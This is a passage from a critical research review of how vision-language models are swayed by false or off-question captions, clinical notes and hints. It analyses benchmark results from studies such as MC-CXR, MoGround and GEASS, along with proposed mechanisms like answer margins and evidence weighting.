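| None | 26.3% | 64.0% |
| False, hedged | 39.1% | 64.1% |
| False, plain | 48.3% | 62.5% |
| False, original wording | 7.9% | 39.1% |

On ordinary images, the mild false text barely lowered accuracy, while the original version lowered it a lot. On unusual images, the two mild versions raised accuracy above its level without text, but the original version lowered it to 7.9%. The other five models, by contrast, each scored highest on unusual images with the original false text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 8.6% to 52.3%.

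Models probably scored higher with false sentences because the score without text measures something other than how well they read images. The questions often ask what is usual, such as which utensil people typically use to eat soup from a bowl, but the scoring accepts only what the image shows. A model that correctly sees the fork in the image might still answer "spoon", because that is the correct answer to the question as written. Lai and Huang take the low image-only scores as confirmation that the images conflict with common sense, but the scores could equally be low because models took the questions literally.

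The prompts also differed. Both told the model to answer from the image, but the prompt used with added text also told it to prioritize the image if the two disagreed. That instruction may have raised the other five models' scores by making clear that the question was about this particular bowl of soup. GPT-5.1's score fell from 26.3% to 7.9% despite the same instruction, but the drop still reflects both the changed prompt and the false text.

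It is safer to compare the versions of the false text with one another, because they presumably shared a prompt. GPT-5.1 scored 48.3% with plain false sentences and 7.9% with the original ones, so the wording clearly mattered. It is less clear why the original did so much harm, because the versions differ in length, detail, hedging and how firmly they make claims about the image, and Lai and Huang acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

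Even with a correct description of the unusual scene, GPT-5.1 scored only 17.8% on these questions, 10 points more than with the false one. If it had simply been copying the text, the correct description should have brought its accuracy close to 100%. The low score also makes its text-following rate hard to interpret. A judge found that 92.0% of GPT-5.1's answers agreed with the false text, but "spoon" counts as agreement whether the model took it from the text or from general knowledge.

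The largest change came when GPT-4o replaced the original writer and wrote new text for 100 of the unusual images. GPT-5.1's accuracy with false text was then 68.0%. Lai and Huang give no score for the original text on those 100 images, which might have been easier than the rest, but that can't explain the whole difference. With the original text, GPT-5.1 answered 7.9% of 499 images correctly, or about 39. Even if all 39 were among these 100, its accuracy on them would have been 39%, so the rewriting must account for at least 29 points. Part of this could come from new questions, because Lai and Huang mention only the images and the correct answers as unchanged.

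With GPT-4o's text, the truth of the sentence affected GPT-5.1's score more than before. The model scored 93.0% with true text and 68.0% with false text, a gap of 25 points. The gap was at most 6 points for the three other models tested, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher with false text (89%) than with true text (83%). The test used only 100 images, so differences that small could be due to chance.

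A figure such as 7.9% therefore depends on the writer of the false text, the questions and the prompt as well as on GPT-5.1. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the model is almost helpless against false text, rather than moderately robust, as the 68.0% would suggest. The order of the models was somewhat more stable. GPT-5.1 had the lowest score with false text from either writer, so it may be more susceptible than the others. But Qwen3-VL's instruction-tuned version was 28 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 with Gemini's text and 4 points behind it with GPT-4o's. A developer whose model will use retrieved captions would learn more from testing it on a sample of them than from any published score.

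All of these scores also depend on reference answers that Gemini 3 Flash wrote. GPT-4o mini judged the models' answers against them, and human markers agreed with nearly all the judgements they checked. Nobody independently checked whether the reference answers matched the images.

### Misleading notes and misleading X-rays

Radiologists read a chest X-ray together with the reason for the examination, earlier reports and earlier images, so hospitals have good reason to give a model this material too. Any of it can be outdated or belong to the wrong patient. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested how models respond when this material points to the wrong finding, and compared misleading text with misleading visual material.

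The benchmark has 240 X-rays from 233 patients. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding and chose a plausible wrong one. The model had to pick from 12 options. The radiologist rewrote three kinds of text to indicate the wrong finding, without changing details such as location and severity. The misleading visual material was either an earlier X-ray from another patient who had the wrong finding, or an arrow on the current X-ray that pointed away from the abnormality. Each kind also had a reliable version, such as the patient's own earlier X-ray or an arrow in the right place.

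Lee and colleagues calculated each model's flip rate, which they call the switch-to-wrong rate, and then the share of flipped answers that matched the wrong finding. The averages over ten models were:

| Material added | Flip rate, reliable version | Flip rate, misleading version | Flipped answers that match the wrong finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the examination | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
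| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note on the current X-ray | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the current X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Misleading arrows flipped about as many answers as misleading reports did, but the new answers matched the suggested wrong finding less often. After misleading text, 713 of 956 flipped answers (74.6%) matched that finding, compared with 78 of 443 (17.6%) after misleading visual material. The other flipped answers after visual material were spread across other findings. All ten models showed this difference, and it remained large when Lee and colleagues left out the preliminary notes, which had the strongest effect.

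The three kinds of text also differ in how directly they contradict the image. A preliminary note describes the current X-ray, so a false note gives a false answer to the question. An earlier report describes an earlier X-ray and could have been true at the time. The reason for the examination records only what the doctor had in mind when ordering it. The flip rates fall in that order, which fits the idea that text does more harm the more directly it answers the question. Lee and colleagues did not vary directness separately from formality or apparent authority, so the notes may also have changed more answers because they sounded like a radiologist's conclusions.

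The benchmark's main weakness is that the models were bad at reading the X-rays. Their image-only accuracy ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%, and guessing among 12 options would give 8.3%. Llama 3.2 11B got 20 of the 240 right, exactly the number expected from guessing. Any change to the prompt can easily turn a lucky guess into a wrong answer, which may be why even reliable material flipped 29% of right answers on average.

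Compared with the reliable versions, misleading notes raised the flip rate by 65 points, earlier reports by 33, arrows by 19, reasons for the examination by 14 and earlier X-rays by 6 or 7. The figure for notes is somewhat inflated because a reliable note states the correct finding, so models change right answers less often than they would with neutral text.

Poor image reading also complicates the comparison between text and images. Another patient's X-ray can draw a model towards the wrong finding only if the model recognises that finding in it, and these models seldom recognised findings at all. A misleading note names the wrong finding, while an arrow only draws attention to a part of the lung. So the low rate of 17.6% might mean that models trust images less than text, or just that they couldn't tell which finding the images were meant to suggest. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that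 they did not check whether the visual material alone would lead a model to the wrong finding. A fairer test would use only those earlier X-rays that the model labels with the wrong finding when it sees them alone.

The result for text is better supported. A second radiologist reviewed 51 of the cases and agreed that every misleading reason and report pointed to the intended wrong finding, but confirmed the correct finding in only 43. Recent proprietary models were also affected. In a repeat run, GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 56 of the 73 findings it had first identified correctly when it was given a misleading preliminary note. The model had to reply with a single letter and used minimal reasoning. An instruction to prefer the image when it disagreed with the note reduced the number of changed answers to 30.

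These errors would be hard to notice in a clinic. If a model's answer matches the preliminary note, a doctor could easily take it as independent confirmation, even though the model may have got the answer from the note.

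## False or irrelevant text about details the question does not ask for

Text that doesn't address the question usually lowers accuracy much less than text that answers it wrongly. But models lost more right answers when a caption mentioned the wrong answer options in passing, and they also seem to lose more when a full description of the image omits the small object the question is about.

### Accurate captions and the type of image

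In MoGround's main set, where the captions are accurate but leave out the answer, Zhou and colleagues found flip rates that varied with the type of image:

| Model | Photographs | Charts | Paintings | Radiology | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 2.2% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.6% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 12.7% | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.8% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 5.9% |
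| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.4% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 10.9% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 6.7% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.0% | 14.5% | 8.9% | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| Average | 6.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% | 10.5% | 7.8% |

On average, captions changed more answers about charts and radiology images than about photographs, but Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaVA-1.5-7B changed a larger share of their answers on photographs than on any other type of image. Zhou and colleagues also describe paintings as more prone to distraction than photographs, but the average was slightly lower for paintings (6.2%) than for photographs (6.8%).

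About half of the questions concern photographs and only 255 concern radiology images, so the radiology figures for individual models are rough. If a model answers 200 of the radiology questions correctly and then changes 20 of those answers, its flip rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%.

One chart question shows how an accurate caption can mislead. The question asks for India's unemployment rate in 2007, and the caption mentions only that the lowest rate occurred in that year. The correct option is 0.053, but a model that relies on the word "lowest" might choose the lowest option, 0.03. Chart captions tend to mention years, extremes and amounts, which are also what chart questions ask for. My guess is that this may be one reason why models do badly on charts. Flip rates also tend to be higher where a model reads the images less accurately.

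Not all of the radiology questions are medical. In one example, the caption describes the degeneration of a nerve tract in the brain, and the question asks which number follows the letter P on the scan. If the caption changes a model's answer to a question like this, it shows that captions can disturb the reading of a printed label, but it isn't evidence of how they affect a diagnosis.

The captions also corrected some answers, so the overall accuracy of the seven models fell by only 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points. But a user cannot tell which answers the captions changed.

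### How much of the effect comes from the content

The three control texts of the same length all flipped fewer answers than the accurate captions did. One control was the caption of another image, always of the same type, so a chart came with another chart's caption.

| Text added | Average flip rate | Range over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate caption | 7.8% | 3.4% to 13.6% |
| Caption of another image | 5.8% | 2.8% to 10.8% |
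| Accurate caption, words shuffled | 5.6% | 2.4% to 10.7% |
| Filler | 3.6% | 2.1% to 6.9% |

The shuffled caption flipped 2.0 percentage points more answers than the filler, and putting the words back in order added another 2.2. So the distraction comes partly from the caption's vocabulary and partly from what its sentences mean. In all seven models, the accurate caption flipped the most answers and the filler the fewest.

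The results also suggest that a caption is more distracting when it describes the image the model is given. A description of another chart might be easier to ignore because so little of it matches the image, although Zhou and colleagues did not examine whether the models detected the mismatch.

### Captions that tempt a model towards a wrong option

The captions in MoGround's main set came from existing collections and were not designed to mislead. Three questions from the harder, hand-written set show how its captions can lead a model towards a wrong option.

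- A painting shows a view of St. Petersburg, and the question asks what can be seen at the top. The options are a fading grey colour, the sun, an eagle and pigeons. The caption mentions the city's sunny weather, the eagle as a sacred animal and pigeons as messengers, but not the grey colour, which is the right answer.
- A chart shows the value of chewing gum exports, and the question asks for the approximate value in 2017. The right answer is 5,400,000. The caption gives a 2017 figure of 1,000,000 for developed EU countries, and 1,000,000 is one of the wrong options.
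- A photograph shows a shop full of straw hats, and the question asks for the colour that only one hat has. The answer is red. The caption lists white, blue, green, beige and black hats, and adds that very few are blue or black.

On the hand-written set, the seven open-weight models changed 27.4% of their right answers on average, compared with 7.8% on the main set. The rates ranged from 11.3% for InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 55.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The captions are the most likely cause of the increase, because the models scored about the same on both sets when given only the image, averaging 75% on the hand-written set and 74% on the main one.

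The average corresponds to only about a dozen changed answers per model, but the difference between the two sets is large enough that this small number does not undermine it.

Part of the increase could come from the wrong options' words appearing in the prompt. Niu and colleagues found that text-only models give a higher probability to any word they have already seen in the prompt, and a multiple-choice question offers several such words as possible answers. But some of these captions do more than mention an option. The chart question names no region, so a reader could take the EU figure as its answer. "Very few blue and black ones" comes close to suggesting that blue or black is the rare colour. Captions like these are borderline cases between off-question and contradicting text, which is consistent with their average flip rate falling between the usual results for the two.

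### A model's own description of the image

Developers sometimes have a model describe an image first and then give it that description along with the question, hoping it will notice more. *GEASS* (Li and Zhang, 2026) tested this with four open-weight models. On HallusionBench, a benchmark of visual illusions and other images that models often misread, adding the model's own description lowered InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 66.7% to 59.9%. The accuracy of a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained to write out its reasoning before answering fell from 61.2% to 51.3%.

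To find out which questions models answer less accurately when given a caption, Li and Zhang built a test from 425 photographs with two questions each. The first question is about the whole scene, such as whether a giraffe is feeding from a tree. The second is about a small object away from the centre, such as a second giraffe lying in the lower left corner. These small objects cover 2.1% of the image on average and never more than 5%. Both questions come with the same caption, so differences between photographs or captions cannot explain why accuracy rises on one type of question and falls on the other.

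Averaged over the four models, the captions raised accuracy on whole-scene questions from 65.4% to 70.1% and lowered it on detail questions from 70.8% to 63.2%. With the captions added, each model got wrong between 14% and 21% of the detail questions it had answered correctly from the image alone. These rates are higher than almost all of those in MoGround's main set, even though the models had written the captions themselves.

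Li and Zhang attribute the difference to what the captions mention. A model asked to describe a picture names the most prominent things and skips the rest. In one example, a long, mostly accurate caption of a bathroom photograph mentions the large mirror, the sink and the person taking a picture, but leaves out a potted plant, a stool and a second mirror. For about three quarters of the detail questions, the caption left out the object being asked about, and accuracy on those questions fell by 10 to 14.5 points. Where the caption did mention the object, accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points.

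Accuracy on whole-scene questions also rose when the caption mentioned what the question asked about and fell when it didn't. Li and Zhang conclude that the caption's coverage determines whether it helps, whatever the type of question. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because only 54 to 72 whole-scene questions per model had captions that didn't mention what was asked about. The drops of 5 to 7 points on those questions amount to three to five questions per model.

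The reasoning model also answered the questions with other texts of the same length:

| Text added | Whole-scene questions | Detail questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 68.0% |
| Filler | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| The same caption, words shuffled | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Caption of another image | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| Its own caption | 67.4% | 58.4% |

The model's own caption lowered its score on detail questions by almost 10 points, while the caption of another image lowered it by less than 3. MoGround also shows that a description of the right image does more harm than a description of a different one.

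A detailed caption that doesn't mention an object could also suggest that the object isn't in the picture. Results from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are present, fit this explanation. Li and Zhang ran the four models on three versions of it. With captions, overall accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points, but the share of present objects that the models recognised fell by 1.8 to 4.0 points in all twelve comparisons. If models do treat an omission as evidence that an object is absent, some of the harm on detail questions comes from an implied false answer. Splitting the detail questions by whether the right answer is yes or no would help to test this.

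The exact scores in *GEASS* may be unreliable, because several match no whole number of right answers. For example, it reports 65.3% on 425 detail questions, but 277 right answers would give 65.2% and 278 would give 65.4%. Averaging over repeated runs is an unlikely explanation, because the models always chose their most probable answer. The preprint also marks some of its additional runs as unfinished. Its main result is plausible, since MoGround also shows accurate captions changing right answers, but the size of the effect needs confirmation.

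### Science questions with irrelevant and contradictory hints

I-ScienceQA, the set of school science questions with misleading hints, mixes several kinds of text. Liu and colleagues added a hint to each of 2,000 questions that had none, and inserted distracting material into the useful hints of 2,000 others.

Liu, Chen and colleagues report results on both parts for 15 models in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, the 2026 conference version of the work. The added hints lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points (range 0.4 to 9.05), and distractions inside useful hints lowered it by 2.5 points (range 1.0 to 8.25). The second drop may be smaller because the useful text helped models keep the right answer, but the two parts use different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

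For one model, VL-Rethinker, the paper separates the added hints by type:

| Type of hint | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Contradictory | −3.0 |
| Misleading | −2.9 |
| Ambiguous | −1.4 |
| Irrelevant | −1.3 |
| Non sequitur | 0.0 |

We would expect contradictory hints to do more harm than irrelevant ones, and they lowered this model's accuracy more than twice as much. But Liu and colleagues spread the 2,000 questions evenly over the types of hint, so each of these five types has at most 400, and the gap between contradictory and irrelevant hints is only about seven questions or fewer.

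The breakdown by hint type also conflicts with VL-Rethinker's overall result. The model's accuracy fell by 5.75 points over all added hints, more than it fell for any single type, but an average can't be larger than every value in it. The paper also reports that 89.67% of the model's answers were right both before and after the hint, although its accuracy with hints was only 82.30%. At least one of these analyses must have used different questions or scoring. The order of the hint types may still be correct, but the sizes of the drops can't be combined with the main results.

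I-ScienceQA's labels "contradictory" and "irrelevant" don't correspond exactly to contradicting and off-question text either. In the paper's example of its method, the hint "The Earth is actually flat" is added to a question about whether an object is scratchy or shiny. The hint is false but unrelated to the object, so in ENTRAP-VL's terms it would be random and counterfactual. I-ScienceQA therefore contains false off-question text, but the published scores don't show its effect separately.

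Two features of the benchmark make it less informative about images. Some of the questions with hints have no image, so part of the accuracy drop reflects distraction in text-only questions. The developers of InternVL2 and LLaVA also trained these models on ScienceQA, the source of the benchmark's questions. A model that has memorized an answer depends less on the picture and the hint, which might be one reason why InternVL2 8B lost only 1.2 points when Liu and colleagues added hints.

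Liu and colleagues also found this effect outside school science. When they inserted distracting text into RealWorldQA, another set of questions about images, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 62.1% for Qwen2-VL, from 56.5% to 54.4% for LLaVA, and from 61.3% to about 58% for GPT-4o.

### Partly false captions of scientific figures

A caption can also be mostly right and still contain errors. In the SciFigBench test by Oamen and colleagues, eight models described scientific figures whose captions made false claims only about secondary details, such as minor trends. A full description should still cover these details, so the false claims contradict something the model has to report. The experiment therefore doesn't test errors that lie outside the task.

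The models differed enormously in how often they repeated the false claims. On the claims that their descriptions addressed, they followed the figure over the caption between 5% and 89% of the time. Yet the descriptions were better on the whole with these captions than with none. GPT-4o compared every description with a checklist that came from an expert's description of the same figure, and a fixed set of rules turned the errors into a score:

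description score = 100 − (100 × penalty points) ÷ (5 × number of checklist items)

The score cannot fall below zero. Wrong, missing and unclear information all add penalty points. With a checklist of 20 items, each penalty point lowers the score by one. The averages over the eight models were:

| Caption | Number of figures | Average description score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 250 | 78.6 |
| None | 100 | 77.5 |
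| Partly false | 100 | 80.6 |

All eight models scored higher with the partly false captions than with no caption. Gemma-3-27B gained 10 points and the others gained between 0.8 and 4.5. A difference of a point or two could be chance in a set of this size, but it would be surprising if all eight models improved by chance.

The gain makes sense because even a caption with two or three errors can identify the figure's subject and explain its axes and abbreviations. The model can then cover checklist items that it would otherwise have missed or misread. Suppose that, on a 20-item checklist, the caption prevents eight penalty points for missing information but adds five for a false trend. The model's description score rises by three points, although the description now contains an error that the caption introduced. If the checklist doesn't include that trend, the error doesn't lower the score.

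Phi-4 Multimodal followed the caption on 95% of the false claims it addressed, yet its description score rose from 59.5 without a caption to 61.7 with one. Anyone who looked only at this measure of overall quality would include such captions without learning that the model was copying their errors.

The comparison with correct captions is less useful. Six of the eight models scored higher with partly false captions than with correct ones, although Oamen and colleagues write that most models' scores fell between those with no caption and those with a correct caption. The correct captions came with all 250 figures and the false ones with only 100, and those 100 figures may have been easier to describe. To measure how the false claims affected scores, we would need scores with correct captions for the same 100 figures.

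In another test, the models saw a whole page from a paper and had to describe a figure on it. Their scores were 4 to 34 points lower than when they saw the figure alone with its correct caption. The text of the paper reporting the test gives these drops as 2 to 5 points for most models, but its table has only one drop in that range. The surrounding paragraphs may have distracted the models, but the figure also takes up less of the image when it is part of a page, which makes its labels harder to read. The test therefore doesn't show that the text caused the drops.

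### False text that leaves the answer alone

None of these experiments isolates the effect of false text about details the question does not ask for, such as "Four boats head for the harbour" when the photograph shows three boats and the question is about the colour of a sail. The closest results come from captions that belong to other images, most of which presumably misdescribe the image the model is shown. These captions did less harm than accurate ones in both MoGround and Li and Zhang's test.

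Neither study reports checking whether those captions gave a wrong answer to the question. If some did, the true effect of off-question captions from other images would be even smaller. Zhou and colleagues did use a language model to screen MoGround's retrieved captions for wrong answers. In one example, the caption for a question about who is in a bed is "the other bed in the room". With these captions, the seven models changed 0.6% to 5.3% of their right answers to 2,261 questions about photographs, or 2.6% on average.

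Even this low flip rate of 2.6% may be partly due to contradicting text. Two human auditors each examined about 190 of the items that remained in the full set, which also includes questions about written passages. One found two items in which the added material conflicted with an answer option, and the other found four. That is only 1% or 2% of the items, but contradicting text changes so many answers that a few such captions could account for a noticeable part of the flip rate. Nobody checked the retrieved captions against the photographs, so some may also happen to be true.

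These results suggest that falsehood alone doesn't make a caption distracting. But a caption from another image differs from an accurate one in almost everything it mentions, while a realistic error is usually much smaller. For example, a caption might describe the right boats in the right harbour and get only their number wrong. This caption might distract models as much as the correct version, because both concern the same scene. It might even distract them less, if the wrong number made them rely less on the rest of the caption.

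A direct test would use two versions of each caption that differ in one detail, such as three boats or four boats, and ask about the colour of the sail. The same captions could also accompany the question "How many boats are there?", which the false version would answer incorrectly. Comparing the flip rates would show how much the effect of a false statement depends on whether it answers the question. ENTRAP-VL's contradictory statements could be used for this once someone sorts them by whether they answer the question. Both versions should avoid the words of the answer options, since results with MoGround's hand-written captions suggest that mentioning a wrong option can mislead a model even when the caption makes no claim about the answer.

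## Why the text prevails inside the model

A caption changes a model's answer when it shifts the scores of the possible answers by more than the gap the image created between them. Most of the evidence fits this explanation. When a model reads an image poorly, the gap is small and almost any text can change the answer. A caption that states an answer can outweigh even an image that the model reads well. Researchers have also proposed, with less support, that models lose track of which input a piece of information came from, and that training on large amounts of text makes them favour text.

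### Poorly read images

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's flip rate falls as its grounding strength rises, and that the relation is close to a straight line:

flip rate ≈ 27 − 0.26 × grounding strength (both in per cent)

By this formula, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly from the image alone loses about 3.6% of its right answers when a caption is present, and one that answers 50% correctly loses about 14%. The researchers fitted the line to 70 points from seven models, with a correlation of −0.90. Each point represents one model, one type of material and one modality that holds the answer. When they left one model out of the fit and predicted its flip rates from the others, the predictions were off by 1.6 percentage points on average.

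The correlation makes the relationship look slightly stronger than it is. In 28 of the 70 cases, an easy caption contained the answer and the added material was an image. The models got nearly all of these questions right and almost never changed an answer, so these points cluster at one end of the line. For questions about images, the correlation is −0.82.

Lucky guesses probably make the line steeper too. They may make up about 40% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's right answers but only 5% of InternVL3-8B's. If captions overturned a third of these guesses and no other answers, the flip rates would be about 13% and just under 2%, compared with measured rates of 13.6% and 3.4%. So guessing could explain much of the difference between weak and strong models.

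Models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so Zhou and colleagues also varied accuracy within each model by shrinking the images. They measured flip rates at six resolutions, and the 84 results lay along the same line, with a correlation of −0.91. This is the best evidence that poor reading of the image causes flips, because the models themselves didn't change. It doesn't show whether the flips came from more guessing or from less certain readings, since smaller images would cause both.

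The flip rate hardly correlated with the number of parameters (0.09), although all seven models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It also hardly correlated with accuracy from the other modality alone (−0.22). Zhou and colleagues conclude that the flip rate depends on the weakness of the source that holds the answer, not the strength of its competitor. But they could hardly have found otherwise, because they kept only questions that the competing source could not answer.

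The line also holds only for ordinary captions. For MoGround's hand-written set of tempting captions, where image-only accuracy averaged 75%, the line predicts a flip rate of 7.5%, but the measured rate was 27.4%.

### The answer margin and the layer where the answer is fixed

Grounding strength describes a model's performance on a whole set of questions, but the answer margin is more useful for a single question. Zhou and colleagues measured this margin in the image-only run, then checked which answers changed when they added the caption. In pairs of one answer that changed and one that didn't, the changed answer had the smaller margin 87% of the time on the main set and 92% on the set with retrieved captions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

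A caption flips a model's answer when it shifts the scores by more than the answer's original margin over the alternative. If a caption raises the score for "blue" by 1 relative to the score for "red", an answer of "red" with a margin of 0.5 changes to "blue", while one with a margin of 4 stays the same. The size of the shift depends on the caption. On the same questions, real captions flipped about twice as many answers as filler of the same length, so Zhou and colleagues go too far when they write that distraction "is decided before the caption arrives".

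To find out where in the model the answer changes, the researchers used the logit lens. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which updates the vector for each token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into scores for the next word. The logit lens applies this conversion to the vectors from earlier layers, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

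In the early layers, each of the four option letters had a probability of about 25%. One letter then rose sharply at a point between 45% and 89% of the way through the layers, depending on the model (between layers 18 and 36 in a 40-layer model). For questions on which the caption changed the answer, a wrong letter rose at this point and the right one fell below 25%. So on average, the right letter never took a lead that the caption could overturn.

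The logit lens can detect an answer only in a form that the model's output step can decode. A model might settle on "blue" well before it settles on the letter C, and the lens would show only the letter.

In a further experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Zhou and colleagues stored the final token's vector from layer 28 of the image-only run and inserted it at the same place in the run with the caption. This restored the right answer in 93.5% of the flipped cases, compared with 24.3% when the vector came from a different question. With four options, another question's letter would match the right one about a quarter of the time, so by this layer the vector probably carries little more than the chosen letter. The experiment therefore shows that the answer is settled by layer 28, but not how the caption changed it. The researchers also removed the internal features that were most active when captions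 changed answers, but this repaired no more answers than removing random features. They found no general "distraction" signal shared by these flips.

### Adding up the evidence

A caption that names a wrong answer pushes much harder than one that says nothing about the question. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, proposed a formula that predicts which answer wins when the image supports one and the text another:

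preference = (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence) + prior

The preference, the two kinds of evidence and the prior are all log-odds, here the natural logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by that of the image's answer. Positive values favour the text's answer and negative values the image's. The prior is the model's preference when it has only the question. The text evidence is the change in that preference when the model also has the text, and the image evidence is the change when it has the image instead. The researchers measure all of these directly and fit only the two weights. If both weights are 1, each source has the same effect whether or not the model also has the other, as it would for an ideal reasoner with two independent sources.

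Take the photograph with the red sail and a caption that says the sail is blue. Suppose the image alone gives a log-odds of 2 for red, which makes red about 7 times as probable as blue. The caption alone gives 3 for blue, which makes blue about 20 times as probable as red. The model has no prior preference, and it weights the image 1.2 times as heavily as the text. The sum is:

(1 × 3) + (1.2 × −2) + 0 = 0.6

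The result is positive, so the model answers "blue", with a probability of about 65%. The text prevails (3 against 2.4) even though the model gives more weight to the image. For "red" to win, the model would have to weight the image more than 1.5 times as heavily as the text. "Red" would also win with the original weights if garbled words in the caption reduced its evidence from 3 to 2, because the sum would then be −0.4.

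Barua and colleagues tested the formula on 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and street scenes. They blurred the images in steps and replaced growing shares of the words in the text with random ones. The more they degraded either the image or the text, the more the models shifted towards the other's answer. On documents, a 2-pixel blur was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B's average preference from the image to the text, presumably because it made small print illegible.

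The researchers fitted the weights on cases in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the preferences on new questions with both degraded. The formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth, Gemma3-4B. A rival rule, in which the model follows only the source it is more confident about, accounted for only 45% to 61%, so the models seem to blend the two sources. Setting both weights to 1 also gave clearly worse predictions. The fitted weights still worked when the researchers covered parts of the image and weakened the text's support for its answer, instead of using blur and random words.

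### How text and vision can both dominate

In every model and dataset that Barua and colleagues tried, undamaged text supplied stronger evidence than the undamaged image, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. The text states its answer, whereas the model has to work out the image's answer. The two weights varied much more in direction. Qwen2.5-VL-3B weighted text somewhat more heavily, while Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weighted the image more heavily on all three datasets. Qwen3.5-4B shows what happens when the evidence and the weights pull in opposite directions:

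| Questions about | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight | Text's total contribution ÷ image's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Everyday photographs | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| Real-world scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

The model always gives the image at least about one and a half times as much weight as the text. Its answers still lean towards the text on real-world scenes, where the text evidence is nearly three times as strong as the image evidence. They lean towards the image on documents, where the two are closer in strength. Testing on scenes alone would therefore suggest that the model gives text too much weight, while testing on documents alone would suggest that it favours images.

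Published results disagree in this way. Deng and colleagues described a "blind faith in text", but Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, found models with the opposite tendency. They paired images with captions that named the wrong object and asked the models to report the content of one or the other. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had more trouble reporting the caption than the image. Qwen2.5-VL was balanced except on the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it did badly at reporting the image. This fits the idea that text prevails when the image evidence is weak.

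MoGround shows the same variation between models with material that doesn't answer the question. On the set with retrieved distractors, captions changed 2.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's right answers about photographs, while images changed 0.7% of its right answers about written passages. For Qwen2-VL-2B, captions changed 3.0% and images changed 5.6%. As Zhou and colleagues found, models tended to change more answers in the modality they read less accurately.

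The formula can miss blind faith in text because it measures text evidence by the model's own response to the text. A model that accepts any sentence it receives would show strong text evidence and could still have balanced weights. Accepting the text is reasonable when a model has nothing else, but an ideal reasoner would also consider how often such texts are wrong. The formula doesn't show whether a log-odds of 3 is too high for an unsigned caption.

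In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that models follow a claim more often when it appears more authoritative, whether or not it is true. They tested eight decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each instead of writing free text. Adding a wrong conclusion to the prompt made 13% of right answers wrong when it was attributed to a previous system, 17% when it was presented as a user's opinion, 21% when the user was more emphatic, and 29% when it was attributed to a tool. Correct conclusions repaired 59% of errors when attributed to a tool and 34% when attributed to a previous system.

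### Comparison with an ideal observer

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, used nearly the same formula to ask whether models weigh the two sources as they should. They measured the log-odds with the image alone, with a false document and a blank grey image, with a blank image alone, and with the real image and the document together. They then subtracted the blank-image value, which serves as the prior, from the others and fitted:

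combined evidence = (image weight × image evidence) + (text weight × text evidence)

An ideal observer would again have two weights of 1. The four open-weight models had these weights on 2,000 questions about objects, colours and positions:

| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Text weight ÷ image weight | Typical odds of the text's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
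| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 3.72 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 2.71 |

Odds above 1 mean the model tends to choose the text's answer. All the weights are below 1, so each source counted for less in combination than alone. The two LLaVA models gave too much weight to text relative to images, and InternVL3-8B gave too little. LLaVA-1.6-7B preferred the text's answer more strongly than the smallest model did, even though its weights favoured text less. This again shows that the weights alone don't determine which answer a model prefers.

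The three larger models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, and the researchers did not check how this affected the results. A rule with both weights fixed at 1 accounted for only 35% to 56% of the variation. The ideal observer therefore describes these models poorly, though it is still a useful standard to compare them with.

A model's answer might also match the text because the model tends to give that answer anyway. To check this, Basavaraj and Chandel paired questions. For example, one question could show a dog with a document that says "cat", and the other could show a cat with a document that says "dog". A model that follows the text answers "cat" and then "dog", and one that follows the image answers "dog" and then "cat". But in 28% to 41% of the pairs, the models gave the same answer twice, which the researchers attribute to a preference for that concept.

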